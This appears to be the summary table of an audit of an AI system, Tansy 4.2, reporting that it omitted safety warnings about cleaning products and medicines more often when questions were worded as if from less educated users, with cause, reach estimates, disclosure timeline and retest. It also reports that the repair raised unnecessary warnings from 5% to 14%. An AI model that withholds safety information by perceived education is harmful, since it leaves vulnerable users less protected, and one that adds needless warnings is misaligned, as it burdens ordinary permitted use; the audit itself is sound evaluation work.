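| Conclusion | False as worded, for the version and questions tested |
| System | Tansy 4.2, English text questions about cleaning products and medicines, filters off |
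| Main result | In 400 pairs, the warning was missing from 60 less educated versions and 36 more educated ones: a gap of 6 points (95% interval 0.7 to 11.3, allowing for shared templates) |
| Supporting results | Gap of 5.5 points in a repeat and 5 points on new questions. Steering towards "less educated" raised missing warnings to 14%, against 10.5% for random changes |
| Evidence | Moderate. If answers within a template are more alike than assumed, the main interval includes zero |
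| Severity | Harm to one person: medium. Conversations affected: high. Reversibility: medium. Vulnerability: medium. Chance to notice: medium |
| Estimated reach | 12,000 extra missing warnings a month (1,400 to 22,600); about 7,000 if the steering result is a better guide |
| Suspected cause | Raters preferred short answers without warnings to simply worded questions, as the rating guide encouraged. No retraining experiment has isolated this cause |
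| Not established | Whether anyone was hurt; whether the gap is the same in other languages or long conversations |
| Access refused | Users' conversations; interview with a rating supervisor |
| Disclosure | Developer and hardware chain notified on day 0; two other companies advised to test on day 7; published on day 84 |
| Repair | Filter added on day 6; retrained version ready on day 56 |
| Retest | Retrained version without the filter: gap of 1 point (−2.1 to 4.1). Unnecessary warnings rose from 5% to 14% |
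| Developer's reply | Accepts the result, but argues that product labels reduce the danger. The team considered this and kept its rating |
| Redactions | Strength of the brevity reward; contractor's name. The mediator allowed a description of the guide's example answer, without a quotation |
| Further checks | An outside party holds the full record. The developer will run the reviewed version for qualified teams for one year |
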